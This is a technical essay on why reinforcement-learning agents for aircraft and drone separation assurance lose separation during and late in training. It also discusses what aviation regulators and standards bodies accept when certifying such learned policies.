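When rewards are never positive, as in AAM-Gym, starting every estimate at 0 is optimistic because every untried action looks harmless. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) shows that such optimism can make learning much faster. In one example, the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with episode length when 0 is a pessimistic starting value, but only polynomially when a change to the reward makes 0 optimistic. For aircraft, though, this search means trying each bad action until it has led to a penalty,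 so an algorithm may learn quickly by making many different mistakes early on.

PPO can pass a single penalty back through a whole flight. D2MAV-A calculates advantages with a method that gives an unexpected penalty n decisions later a weight of (γλ)ⁿ, where γ is 0.99 and λ is 0.95, so a penalty ten decisions later has a weight of 0.54. Before the value function has learned to predict danger, the penalty lowers the advantage of every earlier decision in the flight, including the good ones. Training must average over many flights to separate the mistakes from the good decisions. When two aircraft lose separation, both receive the same penalty, even if one did nothing wrong.

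The weight of a later penalty also depends on how often the agent acts. An agent that acts every 12 seconds makes ten decisions in two minutes, but Aziz and Wei's air taxis made 120 in that time. With the same γ and λ, a penalty two minutes after a decision had a weight of only 0.0006. PPO also updates the policy in batches. Aziz and Wei's eight simulators each ran 4,096 seconds of traffic between updates, so each version of the policy controlled about nine hours of traffic before any of its mistakes could lead to an update.

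An earlier penalty shortens the chain. Aziz and Wei penalised an air taxi as soon as its current course and speed would lead to a loss of separation within a set time L. The penalty was proportional to (L − T)/L, where T is the predicted time until the loss. If L were two minutes, the penalty for a loss of separation 30 seconds away would be three quarters of the maximum.

D2MAV-A's reward had a graded term too, equal to −α + δd when the distance d to the nearest aircraft was between 3 and 10 nautical miles. With the published values, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this term is positive, rising from 0.05 at 3 miles to almost 0.4 at 10, so it would reward aircraft for staying fairly close to other traffic. One of the values is probably a misprint, since a δ of 0.01 would give a penalty that shrinks to zero at 10 miles.

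### Aircraft cannot stop

Even a warning at 10 miles comes late for airliners. Two aircraft flying head-on at 450 knots each close at 900 knots, or 3 nautical miles in one 12-second decision interval. If they cross at right angles and are due at the crossing at the same moment, they close at 450 × √2, or 636 knots, which is about 2.1 miles per interval. From 10 miles apart, the crossing pair reaches the 3-mile minimum in 40 seconds, which leaves time for three or four decisions.

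A change of speed takes minutes to separate two aircraft. Suppose one aircraft of the crossing pair slows immediately from 450 to 420 knots and the other continues at 450. To keep them 3 miles apart, the first must slow down about 62 miles before the crossing. The other aircraft reaches the crossing eight minutes, or about 41 decisions, later. An agent that waits until the aircraft are 10 miles apart is several minutes too late, although they are still legally separated. Brittain and colleagues noted that airliners cannot hover or stop at an intersection, so their agents had to plan and coordinate well in advance.

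*Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) calls a state a dead end if the agent will eventually fail from there whatever it does. Ordinary exploration can take a prohibitive number of steps in tasks with many dead ends, especially when the rewards are far away. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) describes the same difficulty in terms of safe states. Near the edge of the set of allowed states, there may be no action that keeps the next state inside it, so the paper defines a smaller control-invariant safe set, from which some available action always keeps the system safe. The crossing pair leaves this smaller set minutes before it loses separation, but a penalty based on distance arrives only near the end.

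Drones and air taxis that can hover can stop to avoid losing separation. In Aziz and Wei's simulator, an air taxi at 120 knots could stop in 24 seconds and about 0.4 nautical miles. An untrained agent is very unlikely to do this, because it would have to choose to slow down 24 times in a row. With three equally likely actions, the probability of that is one in 282 billion. Aircraft that can hover can also end up waiting for one another indefinitely. Aziz and Wei removed any aircraft that was more than 20 minutes late.

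Errors in the Q-values can make an agent act later still. In *UAV Collision Avoidance Policy Optimization with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfe trained DQN to steer one drone away from another and compared it with a policy calculated from a known model. DQN often alerted later, and the delay often led to an NMAC, which in this study meant coming within 1,800 feet. Wulfe suspected that DQN was overestimating its Q-values. Its training target uses the highest of several uncertain estimates, which tends to be too high. If three actions are all worth −0.5 but are estimated at −0.3, −0.5 and −0.7, the target uses −0.3 and the situation looks safer than it is.

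Double DQN reduces this bias by using one network to choose the action and another to estimate its value. The probability of an NMAC fell from 0.000194 to 0.000036, while the probability of an alert rose from 46 to 57 per cent. These figures come from 10,000 test encounters. A probability of 0.000036 corresponds to less than one NMAC in that many encounters, so Wulfe presumably gave some encounters more weight than others. The size of the improvement is uncertain.

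### Encounters the agent has not met

An agent cannot practise every arrangement of traffic. If distance, direction, relative heading and the two aircraft's speeds can each take ten values, there are 100,000 arrangements of two aircraft. A third aircraft adds four more variables, for a total of a billion arrangements. The network therefore has to generalise from the encounters the agent has flown. It uses the same weights for all encounters, so an update after one changes its output in others.

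Early in training, an agent can easily learn the wrong response. Suppose most of its first penalties come from catching up with slower traffic. The updates make it more likely to slow down, perhaps whenever another aircraft is near. When a faster aircraft approaches from behind, slowing down brings the loss of separation sooner. The agent corrects the error only after it has flown enough such encounters, and some of them will end in violations.

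The choice of inputs affects how much of what an agent learns in one encounter it can use in the next. AAM-Gym gives an intruder's position as distances east and north of the ownship. An intruder 2 km ahead of a northbound aircraft is at (0, 2), while one 2 km ahead of an eastbound aircraft is at (2, 0), so the network has to learn that the two situations are alike. Aziz and Wei instead used the distance to the intruder and its direction relative to the ownship's heading. These values are the same in both cases, so what the network learns from one encounter immediately applies to every compass direction.

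They also varied the training traffic, because agents trained on a single route layout often fail on others. Each episode had two routes that could cross at any angle, and up to 20 aircraft with desired speeds of 60 to 120 knots. They tested the agents on this layout and three new ones. Their best network averaged 0.002 near mid-air collisions per episode, compared with 0.027 for a network built only from attention layers.

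Time spent in loss of separation, added up over all pairs of aircraft, varied much more. It averaged 1,016 seconds per episode on the training layout, but only 30 and 97 seconds on two new layouts where three routes merged. Those layouts were probably easier, since every aircraft had the same desired speed of 110 knots. On the third new layout, which had random routes, the average was 1,569 seconds even though there were never more than ten aircraft. Aziz and Wei suggest that speed changes alone are not enough to keep aircraft apart on such routes.

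Wulfe trained a network on simple flight paths and tested it on encounters from a statistical model of real ones. To get a smooth policy, in which similar positions lead to similar advice, Wulfe had to use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of the network during training. Switching off 1 per cent of the units reduced the probability of an NMAC from 0.000195 to 0.000028, with the same uncertainty as before. Dropout rates of 5 per cent or more made the policy too smooth.

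### What better algorithms can reduce

Many early violations come from inefficient learning. Experience replay, earlier penalties and inputs that represent rotated encounters the same way all let an agent learn more from each loss of separation, and Double DQN can remove some of the overestimation that delays its actions. These methods don't change how quickly an airliner can get out of the way, but giving the agent a wider choice of actions does. After a 30-degree turn at 450 knots, an aircraft moves 3 miles to the side of its old track in 48 seconds, whereas slowing by 30 knots took eight minutes to produce the same separation at the crossing.

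Some losses of separation result from trial and error itself. Suppose that in a common situation holding speed leads to a loss of separation in 20 per cent of flights, and slowing down does so in 10 per cent. For the observed difference to reach two standard errors, an agent has to try each action about 100 times, and about 30 of those 200 flights will end in a loss of separation. A better algorithm can share this evidence between similar situations and stop using the worse action sooner. But an agent that starts with no information about the two actions and learns by plain trial and error can get that information only from the flights.

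## Why violations persist or return late in training

An agent's violation rate usually falls quickly at first, but with further training it often levels off above zero and sometimes rises again. In the Dallas drone simulation, near mid-air collisions (NMACs) kept occurring in the 1,300 episodes after the rewards had levelled off.

### When every aircraft is learning

The aircraft usually share one policy, so each update also changes how the intruders behave. This makes the environment non-stationary, meaning that the same action in the same situation may have a different result a thousand episodes later.

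Suppose two aircraft are due at a crossing at the same moment and stay separated only if exactly one of them slows down. Each slows with probability p. The ownship therefore succeeds with probability 1 − p if it slows and p if it holds its speed. When p is 0.3, slowing works 70 per cent of the time, so training makes slowing more likely. But the intruder uses the same network, so it also becomes more likely to slow. If p overshoots to 0.7, slowing works only 30 per cent of the time, and all the earlier experience favours the wrong action. An off-policy algorithm may keep reusing that experience for a long time.

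Small updates would bring p to 0.5, where both actions work equally well and training no longer pushes p in either direction, even though the pair still loses separation half the time. A shared policy can do better only if the two aircraft receive different observations, such as which of them has the other on its right.

Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2020), in *Determining Optimal Conflict Avoidance Manoeuvres At High Densities With Reinforcement Learning*, trained cooperating drones at TU Delft under these conditions. Their agent steered the drones indirectly by adjusting the Modified Voltage Potential (MVP), a geometric rule that predicts where two aircraft will be at their closest and moves the ownship by the shortest distance that restores the minimum separation. For each conflict, the agent chose MVP's look-ahead time, from 0 to 300 seconds, and whether to change speed, heading,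 altitude or some combination. It learned with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), an off-policy algorithm that can output continuous values such as the look-ahead time.

Training took 200 episodes of two simulated hours each, with about 211 drones in the air at once and a minimum separation of 400 metres. The number of losses of separation varied widely between episodes, which the researchers attributed to non-stationarity. An agent penalised only for losses of separation did not improve significantly, while agents also penalised for conflicts, or for time spent in conflict, improved slowly.

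Ribeiro and colleagues suggested that this last agent had too little to learn from, since almost 99 per cent of its decisions led to no loss. Rarity is probably not the whole explanation, because the agent made between 70,000 and 125,000 decisions per episode, and even 1 per cent of those would give it about 700 to 1,250 examples of losses. The agent also observed only the number of intruders in front, behind and on each side, so it could not tell a distant intruder from a close one. In its best training episode, it chose speed and heading changes with a look-ahead of almost five minutes about 99 per cent of the time, which is nearly the same as the best fixed setting the researchers had already found by hand.

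In *Distributed Conflict Resolution at High Traffic Densities with Reinforcement Learning*, Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2022) gave a Soft Actor-Critic agent direct control of heading and speed. It resolved 99.7 per cent of conflicts during training but still had more losses of separation than MVP, partly because its larger turns led to new conflicts. The reward counted every loss of separation in the airspace. With 576 drones flying, a loss between two of them could count against the actions of up to 574 uninvolved drones.

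The agent also learned to always turn right, whatever the geometry of the conflict. A second version, which could also change altitude, tended to turn left. Ribeiro and colleagues described this reliance on one direction as a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, and thought the direction was due to chance. Turning the same way helps two drones coordinate, but probably works less well when several meet.

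### Two companies that train separately

In shared airspace, each operator may train its own policy and keep it private, as the two companies in the Dallas simulation did. In one set of experiments by Sharifi and colleagues, company A had stronger drones, with a top speed of 45 metres per second and a sensing range of 1,000 metres, while company B's had a top speed of 30 metres per second and a range of 750 metres. In another set, both companies had the stronger drones. The table gives NMACs per episode after training. The published parts do not always add up to the totals.

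| Drones | Policies | Within a fleet | Between fleets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Both rule-based | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Different | Both learned | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Different | A learned, B rule-based | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Identical | Both rule-based | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Identical | Both learned | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Identical | A learned, B rule-based | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

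Most of the remaining near mid-air collisions (NMACs) were between drones from different fleets. With identical drones, two learned policies had 83 per cent fewer NMACs within fleets than the hand-written rules, but only 13 per cent fewer between fleets, so differences in hardware cannot explain the gap. Each policy seems to have learned to coordinate with copies of itself much better than with the other company's policy.

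A learned policy was safer with a rule-based fleet than with another learner. This is consistent with the effects of non-stationarity, since the rules never change. The size of the benefit is uncertain because NMACs fell by a factor of 37 with different drones but only by about half with identical ones. The rule-based aircraft also change speed more than necessary to avoid conflicts, which may make them easier to fly with.

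Sharifi and colleagues concluded that the two learned policies had reached an equilibrium, because their rewards levelled off. In game theory, an equilibrium also requires that neither company could do better by changing its policy alone, which the researchers did not test.

They also concluded that the outcome favoured the company with stronger drones. Company A's flights took 7.23 minutes on average and company B's took 8.94, or 24 per cent longer. This gap is weak evidence that A's policy pushed B's drones aside, because B's drones were slower to begin with. At top speed, A's drones would fly the 10.33-kilometre route in 3.8 minutes and B's in 5.7, which is 49 per cent longer. The experiment with identical drones is a fairer comparison. When company A learned and company B followed the rules, A's flights took 9 per cent longer, so A's drones may have given way to B's, which never adapted.

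### Violations become too rare to learn from

As an agent gets safer, it has fewer violations to learn from. Suppose 1 encounter in 10,000 ends in a violation and each update uses a batch of 1,000 encounters. The probability that a batch contains no violation is (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent.

| Violation rate | Average violations per batch of 1,000 | Batches with none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.004% |
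| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 36.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 90.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 99.0% |

Leaving out clipping and the bonus for randomness, PPO changes the network's weights in this direction:

average over the batch of (advantage × gradient of ln π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability the policy assigned to the action it took. A violation outside the batch adds nothing to this average, while the small penalties for delay and speed changes appear in every batch.

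Suppose slowing down has a penalty of 0.001 and is always safe. Holding speed has no penalty unless it leads to a loss of separation, which happens 1 time in 10,000 and has a penalty of 20. The expected penalty for holding speed is therefore 0.002, so slowing down is better. But if 1,000 aircraft hold speed in each batch, about nine batches in ten contain no loss, and holding speed looks better in those batches. When a batch does contain a loss, the average penalty for holding speed appears to be 0.02, ten times its true value. The average over many batches is correct, but most updates move the policy the wrong way. PPO's clipping limits how far one batch can move it back, so a single large correction may not undo nine small errors. The violation rate could then rise gradually until losses are common enough to appear in most batches. If the penalty for a loss were much smaller, holding speed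 would have the higher expected reward.

In practice the signal is slightly less sparse than this. Many rewards include a penalty that starts well before aircraft reach the minimum distance, and a value function that has learned to predict danger can lower the advantage of a risky action even when no violation follows. D2MAV-A had both, but under its final policy one pair of aircraft still seems to have lost separation about every 200 episodes in sector A. At that rate, 86 per cent of its 30-episode updates would have contained no loss of separation.

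Rare violations also make it hard to notice that a policy has become worse. If the rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 10,000, it takes about 120,000 encounters with each version for the expected difference to reach two standard errors. A policy in training changes after every batch of 1,000 encounters, so it would have changed 120 times by then.

### Forgetting

The network uses the same weights for every encounter, so updates from ordinary traffic can overwrite what it learned from an earlier violation. This is called catastrophic forgetting.

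Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, used a simple game to show that an agent can return to a mistake it had learned to avoid. A player on a hill earns more the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. A DQN agent quickly learned to avoid the fall, but after more training it moved uphill wherever it stood. Air traffic poses a similar problem, since the shortest delays often come from flying just outside the minimum separation distance.

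A larger penalty does not solve the problem, because the penalty disappears from the data once newer transitions have pushed the old failures out of DQN's replay buffer. With 100 aircraft acting every 12 seconds in each of 40 parallel simulators, new transitions would replace a buffer of one million in 50 minutes of simulated traffic. Even if the buffer keeps everything, the failures become a smaller and smaller share of it.

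Lipton and colleagues had more success with a separate network that predicts the probability of a catastrophe within a set number of steps. They trained it on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states and kept the dangerous ones permanently. They then subtracted its prediction, multiplied by a constant, from the DQN target. In the hill game, the agents soon stopped falling. In a pole-balancing task, a warning five steps ahead came too late, so they used 20. Airliners that can change only their speed would need a warning several minutes ahead. In the video game Seaquest, however, the method raised the score without reducing the rate of catastrophes.

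In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) directly tested whether continued learning causes late failures. In the video game Pong, they defined moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen as a catastrophe, with a penalty larger than the best possible score. A separate program blocked the move, so they counted attempts to make it. The table gives attempts per episode after the agent had mastered the game.

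| How the agent chose actions | Still learning | Weights frozen |
|---|---|---|
| At random, using the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most likely action | 0.079 | 0 |

In Pong, removing the randomness did not help while the agent was still learning, but freezing its weights did. During learning, the probability of the catastrophic action kept swinging between one in a billion and 0.3 as the agent repeatedly forgot the penalty and relearned it. The size of the effect may be very different in air traffic, which is far more complex than Pong.

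Newer algorithms can still lose performance when the task changes. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained DQN, DDPG and two versions of Soft Actor-Critic on a series of tasks. With every algorithm, performance on an earlier task dropped sharply after at least one change of task, then recovered partly or completely. A new route layout could have the same effect on a separation agent.

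### Getting worse between two checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the network's weights. A policy can perform badly between two checkpoints that both perform well. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* tested weights along a straight line between successive checkpoints. For Soft Actor-Critic, the policies on this line performed almost as well as the checkpoints, but training took a different path, through policies that were much worse for a while.

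Such drops can occur even when the task stays the same, because each update relies on a small random sample of experience. Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, measured this noise for PPO on four simulated walking and running tasks. They updated copies of the same policy with different random samples and recorded each copy's return. The standard deviation of these returns ranged from 106 on one task to 799 on another. When they changed the advantage to discourage situations with extreme possible returns, the spread on the noisiest task fell by 75 per cent. The same change increased the spread on a task where PPO's value estimates already tracked the returns well.

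PPO's clipping does not prevent these setbacks. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, ran PPO 30 times on each of seven control tasks and measured how far the current policy had fallen from the best one so far:

degradation = (best return − current return) / (best return − average return so far)

The formula uses the average return or the current return, whichever is lower. The result is 0 when the current policy is the best yet and 1 when it is no better than average. The median ranged from 0.02 on the easiest task to 0.44 on the hardest.

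Echevarrieta and colleagues recommend testing policies regularly in separate episodes and keeping the best one. Excluding ties, this beat keeping the last policy in 66 per cent of cases with low degradation and in all cases with high degradation. Each test used five episodes, which can be enough to compare returns but would almost never reveal a violation that happens once in 10,000 encounters. A short test can also miss much more common failures. In *NFQ2.0* (2025), another pole-balancing study, all five training runs eventually got worse, and one policy that looked fine in its only test during training dropped the pole in several later tests.

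Another approach is to test each update before adopting it. *Stabilizing Policy Gradient Methods via Reward Profiling* (2025) compares performance before and after an update, then accepts the new weights, rejects them or blends them with the old ones. This reduced collapses with both PPO and DDPG. It should catch a large drop in performance, but detecting a small rise in rare violations would require far more test flights.

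### Searching for rare failures

Adaptive stress testing searches for failures with a second learning algorithm that earns rewards when the system under test fails. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) used this method to find the most likely sequences of events that end in failure. It found several categories of NMAC in a prototype of ACAS X, the family of collision avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xa. The researchers reported these to the developers, and the results became part of the case for certification.

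In *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance*, Guo, Brittain and Wei extended the method to traffic in which many aircraft use a learned policy. In each test, 30 simulated A320s flew along two crossing routes. One or more were adversaries, which used PPO to get as close as possible to other aircraft but, like the rest of the traffic, could only change speed. The researchers assigned these roles at random in each training episode so that the adversaries could not memorise one arrangement.

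With one adversary, an average of 2.02 aircraft per episode came within 3 nautical miles of another, compared with 1.20 when the adversarial aircraft acted at random. With two adversaries, the averages were 3.89 and 2.12. With five, they were 5.30 and 5.20, so the search produced hardly more failures than random actions.

A second search changed the speed limits and left every aircraft under the learned policy. It used Bayesian optimisation, which predicts the number of failures for each untested setting, estimates the uncertainty of that prediction, and then tries the setting where the prediction plus a multiple of the uncertainty is highest. In the worst combination it found, 5.40 aircraft per episode lost separation, compared with 2.60 in the worst randomly chosen combination. When Guo and colleagues combined adversaries with changes to the minimum speed, the worst cases reached 7.00 with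 the search and 4.80 without it.

These numbers do not estimate the risk in normal traffic, where other aircraft do not try to cause a loss of separation. The adversaries' reward did not depend on how likely their behaviour was, unlike the search in the ACAS X study. Some of the failures may also have been unavoidable for an aircraft that can only change speed, in which case training could not prevent them.

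Guo and colleagues suggest using the failures to improve the agent, but did not retrain it. Retraining on them could in principle help with the rare-event problem. If training included a dangerous type of encounter 100 times as often as it normally occurs, a batch that used to contain 0.1 violations on average would contain 10. The agent might then become needlessly cautious, unless each of these encounters were given a hundredth of its usual weight. But repetition alone may not be enough. When Lipton and colleagues trained DQN more often on stored catastrophes, it did no better than before.

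The closest test with separation agents is *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (2026), which trained drones with GPS errors chosen to do the most harm. One addition to the training objective encouraged the policy to act the same way with and without the errors. Used alone, it destabilised training and gave poor results even when GPS worked perfectly. A second addition kept the policy close to its normal behaviour, which preserved performance in good conditions but not when errors were frequent. Only the two together gave consistent results across all error rates. Training can also become unstable when an adversary learns at the same time as the agent, as *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* notes. One way to avoid this is to calculate the harmful errors directly from the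 agent's value function.

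## When training violations become a real-world risk

Almost all the violations estimated so far happened in simulators, where they hurt nobody. They also took little time, since D2MAV-A could complete 3 million simulated flights in three to five hours. They were useful too, because an agent that never lost separation in training might not recognise the situations that lead to it. After training, the developer keeps one set of weights, and the worse versions that caused most of the violations never control a real aircraft. Preventing violations in the simulator might therefore bring the developer no benefit, and might even produce a worse policy.

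This objection holds for an agent that learns only in a simulator and stops learning before release. Hamilton and colleagues note that most reinforcement learning takes place in simulators, because training on physical hardware is slow and expensive, and unrestricted trial and error could damage the machine or injure people nearby. The objection fails if the agent learns on real aircraft, whether from scratch, through fine-tuning after simulator training, or continually in service.

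### Learning outside the simulator

In the Dallas drone simulation, the two fleets learned from scratch and flew about 24,000 flights before their rewards levelled off, with an estimated 2,600 to 4,900 near mid-air collisions (NMACs). Completed flights took roughly eight minutes after training. At that length, 24,000 flights would take about 3,200 flight hours, averaging about one NMAC per hour. The true rate would be higher, because the simulator cut many early flights short by removing the drones. Many of these encounters, at up to 100 metres, would not have ended in contact, but an operator could hardly fly like this over a city. Learning from scratch in the real world is more plausible for small drones kept away from people, such as the quadrotors that some researchers have trained physically.

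Fine-tuning is a more likely reason to train on real aircraft. A simulator may be wrong about wind, sensor delays or how other pilots respond, and Hamilton and colleagues warn that a policy trained in simulation can perform poorly in the real world. Even moving the best AAM-Gym agent to a different simulated scenario raised its risk ratio from 0.01 to 0.49. Further training on real aircraft could correct the resulting errors, and an agent that starts with useful weights should cause far fewer violations than an untrained one.

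Fine-tuning an agent on live traffic brings back exploration. If 100 aircraft each act every 12 seconds, they make 30,000 decisions an hour. A DQN agent that explores 1 per cent of the time would make 300 of these decisions at random, and with three actions, about 200 would differ from the action it rated best. The developer could turn exploration off, but the agent would then learn little about other actions, and each update would still put untested weights in control of real aircraft.

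A safer method is to record real flights, use them to correct the simulator's prediction errors, and retrain the agent in the corrected simulator. Any new violations during retraining then occur only in simulation. However, the recordings will contain few close encounters, so the simulator may remain least accurate for these encounters, even though they are where accuracy matters most.

An agent can also monitor real traffic without controlling it. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), a blog post on draft European guidance, regulators may let developers gather data through such "shadow operations". A separation agent would propose instructions that nobody carried out. Its developer could compare these with the controllers' instructions, but would need a simulator to estimate what would have happened if aircraft had followed the agent's.

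An agent that keeps learning in service could adapt to new routes and aircraft types, but the forgetting and temporary setbacks that occur late in training would then happen with real aircraft.

### Frozen policies and policies that still update

A frozen policy always responds to the same observations with the same action or action probabilities. It can still fail, especially in unfamiliar traffic, but every test flight uses the policy that will enter service. If it fails, engineers can reproduce the encounter and study it.

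When a policy keeps updating, earlier tests apply to weights that no longer control the aircraft, and if violations are rare, the policy may change many times before anyone can tell that it has become less safe.

Developers can still use data from operational flights without letting the agent learn in flight. They can retrain it on the ground every few months, test the new version and release it with frozen weights. The agent adapts more slowly this way, but no aircraft flies with untested weights.

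Certification documents use "offline" for learning that ends before a system enters service. Training in BlueSky is offline in this sense, even though the agent constantly interacts with simulated traffic. An agent trained with reinforcement learning can therefore be fixed software once in service. Machine learning researchers use "offline reinforcement learning" more narrowly, for learning from a fixed set of recorded data with no interaction.

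### What regulators and standards bodies accept

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first released in August 2024 (FAA 2024 slides), separates "learned" AI, which stays the same in operation, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt. The FAA warns that learning AI "may adapt in a manner that degrades performance" (quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics, *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*). According to flyingforaliving's *Static vs. Dynamic*, the FAA expects methods for assuring learning AI to remain in a discovery phase for more than three years, which would mean until at least August 2027.

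The FAA distinguishes AI systems by whether they change after release, so a frozen reinforcement learning policy would count as learned AI. It would still need evidence of safety, but the roadmap does not give detailed certification rules. Instead, the FAA agrees on the evidence with each applicant, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer. In an early project, Collins Aerospace and the FAA agreed on how to show that a small neural network for recommending cruising altitudes meets the rules. The network only advises pilots, so it is much less critical than a system that keeps aircraft apart.

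The March 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives general guidance and concentrates on supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers. Training must take place offline, separately from the fixed model that runs in service. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA would initially accept only offline supervised learning and would exclude functions at the two highest development assurance levels, A and B. The scale runs from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those whose failure would not affect safety.

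In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a draft of its next concept paper, which extends its guidance to reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where people may not be present during the operation. Comments closed on 12 August. EASA's announcement of the draft does not mention learning in service. The guidance does not bind developers.

The binding rules are at an earlier stage. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, almost seven months before the draft guidance on reinforcement learning. It sets general requirements for AI that assists people or works with them, in response to the EU's AI Act. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

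SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, are preparing a joint machine learning standard, called ARP6983 and ED-324, for both onboard and air traffic management systems. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the draft, the first issue allows only offline supervised learning and only functions up to level C or its equivalents in air traffic management. A second issue will add other methods, including reinforcement learning. The committee hoped to publish the first issue in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft in late October, with a target date of 31 December. A separate report on what the standard would need for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

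A separation policy trained by reinforcement learning therefore falls outside the first issue of the industry standard, even if its weights are frozen. It might also exceed the limit on criticality, depending on what happens when it fails. An agent that instructs aircraft directly would probably need a higher assurance level than one whose suggestions a controller checks. In 2022, Razzaghi and colleagues called certifying neural networks for collision avoidance an open problem. The FAA and EASA have since published guidance, but the industry standard will still leave out reinforcement learning, which most separation agents use.

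The FAA, EASA and the standards committee are starting with models that do not change in service. The objection that training happens in simulation will therefore mostly hold for systems that need their approval soon. Learning on real aircraft is more likely to begin in experimental flying. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA sees experimental aircraft, drones and cargo operations as places to gain early experience with AI because the risk is lower.

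### Required and demonstrated safety

For en route airspace, ICAO's target level of safety is 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour in each of the lateral, longitudinal and vertical dimensions. Because a collision between two aircraft counts as two accidents, the limit for each dimension is 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ collisions per flight hour, or one per 400 million flight hours.

After training, D2MAV-A completed 200 episodes without a loss of separation in two of its three sectors. Suppose its true probability of a loss is p per episode. If the episodes are independent, the probability of 200 clean ones is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

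(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/200 = 1.5 per cent

By the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate after n clean trials is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 200 clean episodes therefore rule out only rates above about 1.5 per cent. An agent that lost separation once every 67 episodes, or 2,000 flights, could still have passed. In the third sector, where D2MAV-A seems to have failed once, the limit is about 2.4 per cent.

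These percentages are for losses of separation, while ICAO's target is for collisions. Comparing them requires the probability that a loss of separation becomes a collision, which nobody has published for D2MAV-A. The table shows how much the result depends on that probability. The table assumes that each flight lasts 20 minutes, so an episode with 30 aircraft contains 10 flight hours, and that testing runs as fast as training did.

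| Losses of separation that end in a collision | Clean episodes needed | Flight hours | Time on one workstation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 120 million | 1.2 billion | 150 to 250 days |
| 1 in 100 | 1.2 million | 12 million | 36 to 60 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 12,000 | 120,000 | 22 to 36 minutes |
| 1 in 1 million | 120 | 1,200 | Under a minute |

The first row also gives the number of episodes needed when the test counts only collisions. A fleet of 1,000 real aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would take about 330 years to complete that many. The test in the last row looks much easier, but 200 episodes without a loss of separation would be enough only if no more than about 1 such loss in 600,000 led to a collision.

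That would be a risky assumption for a learned policy. In Li and colleagues' tests with 48 intruders, about 60 per cent of the PPO episodes with a loss of separation also had an NMAC, an approach within 200 metres. The share was about 43 per cent for their diffusion agent. These agents flew in artificially dense traffic, so the shares may not apply elsewhere, but they show that a learned policy that fails may not keep aircraft even a few kilometres apart. ICAO's rule against counting on collision avoidance equipment also applies to this estimate.

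Simulating even 120 million episodes would take 250 workstations only a day. But the result applies only to the simulated traffic. If the simulator leaves out a fault that causes collisions, such as a delay in receiving positions, more runs will not reveal it. The runs must also be independent and representative, so a developer cannot reach the total by repeating one scenario with a deterministic policy.

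A policy that keeps learning can't build up this evidence in the same way. D2MAV-A updated its weights after every 30 episodes in training. If it did the same in service, each version could complete at most 30 episodes without a failure before the next update replaced it, which would rule out only failure rates above about 10 per cent. An assessor would need separate evidence that updates cannot make the policy less safe.

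### What a record of training violations is worth to an assessor

The number of violations during training is a poor indicator of the final policy's safety, as the comparison of D2MAV with D2MAV-A showed. Many violations come from weights the developer has since discarded, or from random actions that a frozen policy might never take. A low total is also weak evidence of safety, since the agent may have trained in easy traffic.

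A record of training violations is more useful if it includes the positions and speeds before each one, because the assessor can then replay those encounters with the final policy. It can also show which kinds of encounter the agent rarely met, where a lack of violations is little evidence of safety. Violations that keep disappearing and returning late in training suggest that the choice of final weights depended partly on luck.

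When a developer tests many saved versions of an agent, some can pass by luck, which can be a serious problem. Suppose 100 versions all lose separation in 1 per cent of episodes, and the developer tests each one for 200 episodes. The probability that a version passes without a failure is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, so about 13 versions will pass. An assessor who saw only the chosen version's result would not know that it was selected from 100. The developer should therefore retest the chosen version on new episodes.

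European and American regulators may weigh training records differently. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA wants developers to document how they produced each version of a model, including the training runs, so that auditors can trace the cause of unexpected behaviour. The FAA is concerned that the draft SAE and EUROCAE standard focuses on the development process rather than the finished system. A record of violations would fit into the documentation EASA wants, but tests of the frozen policy would probably matter more to the FAA.

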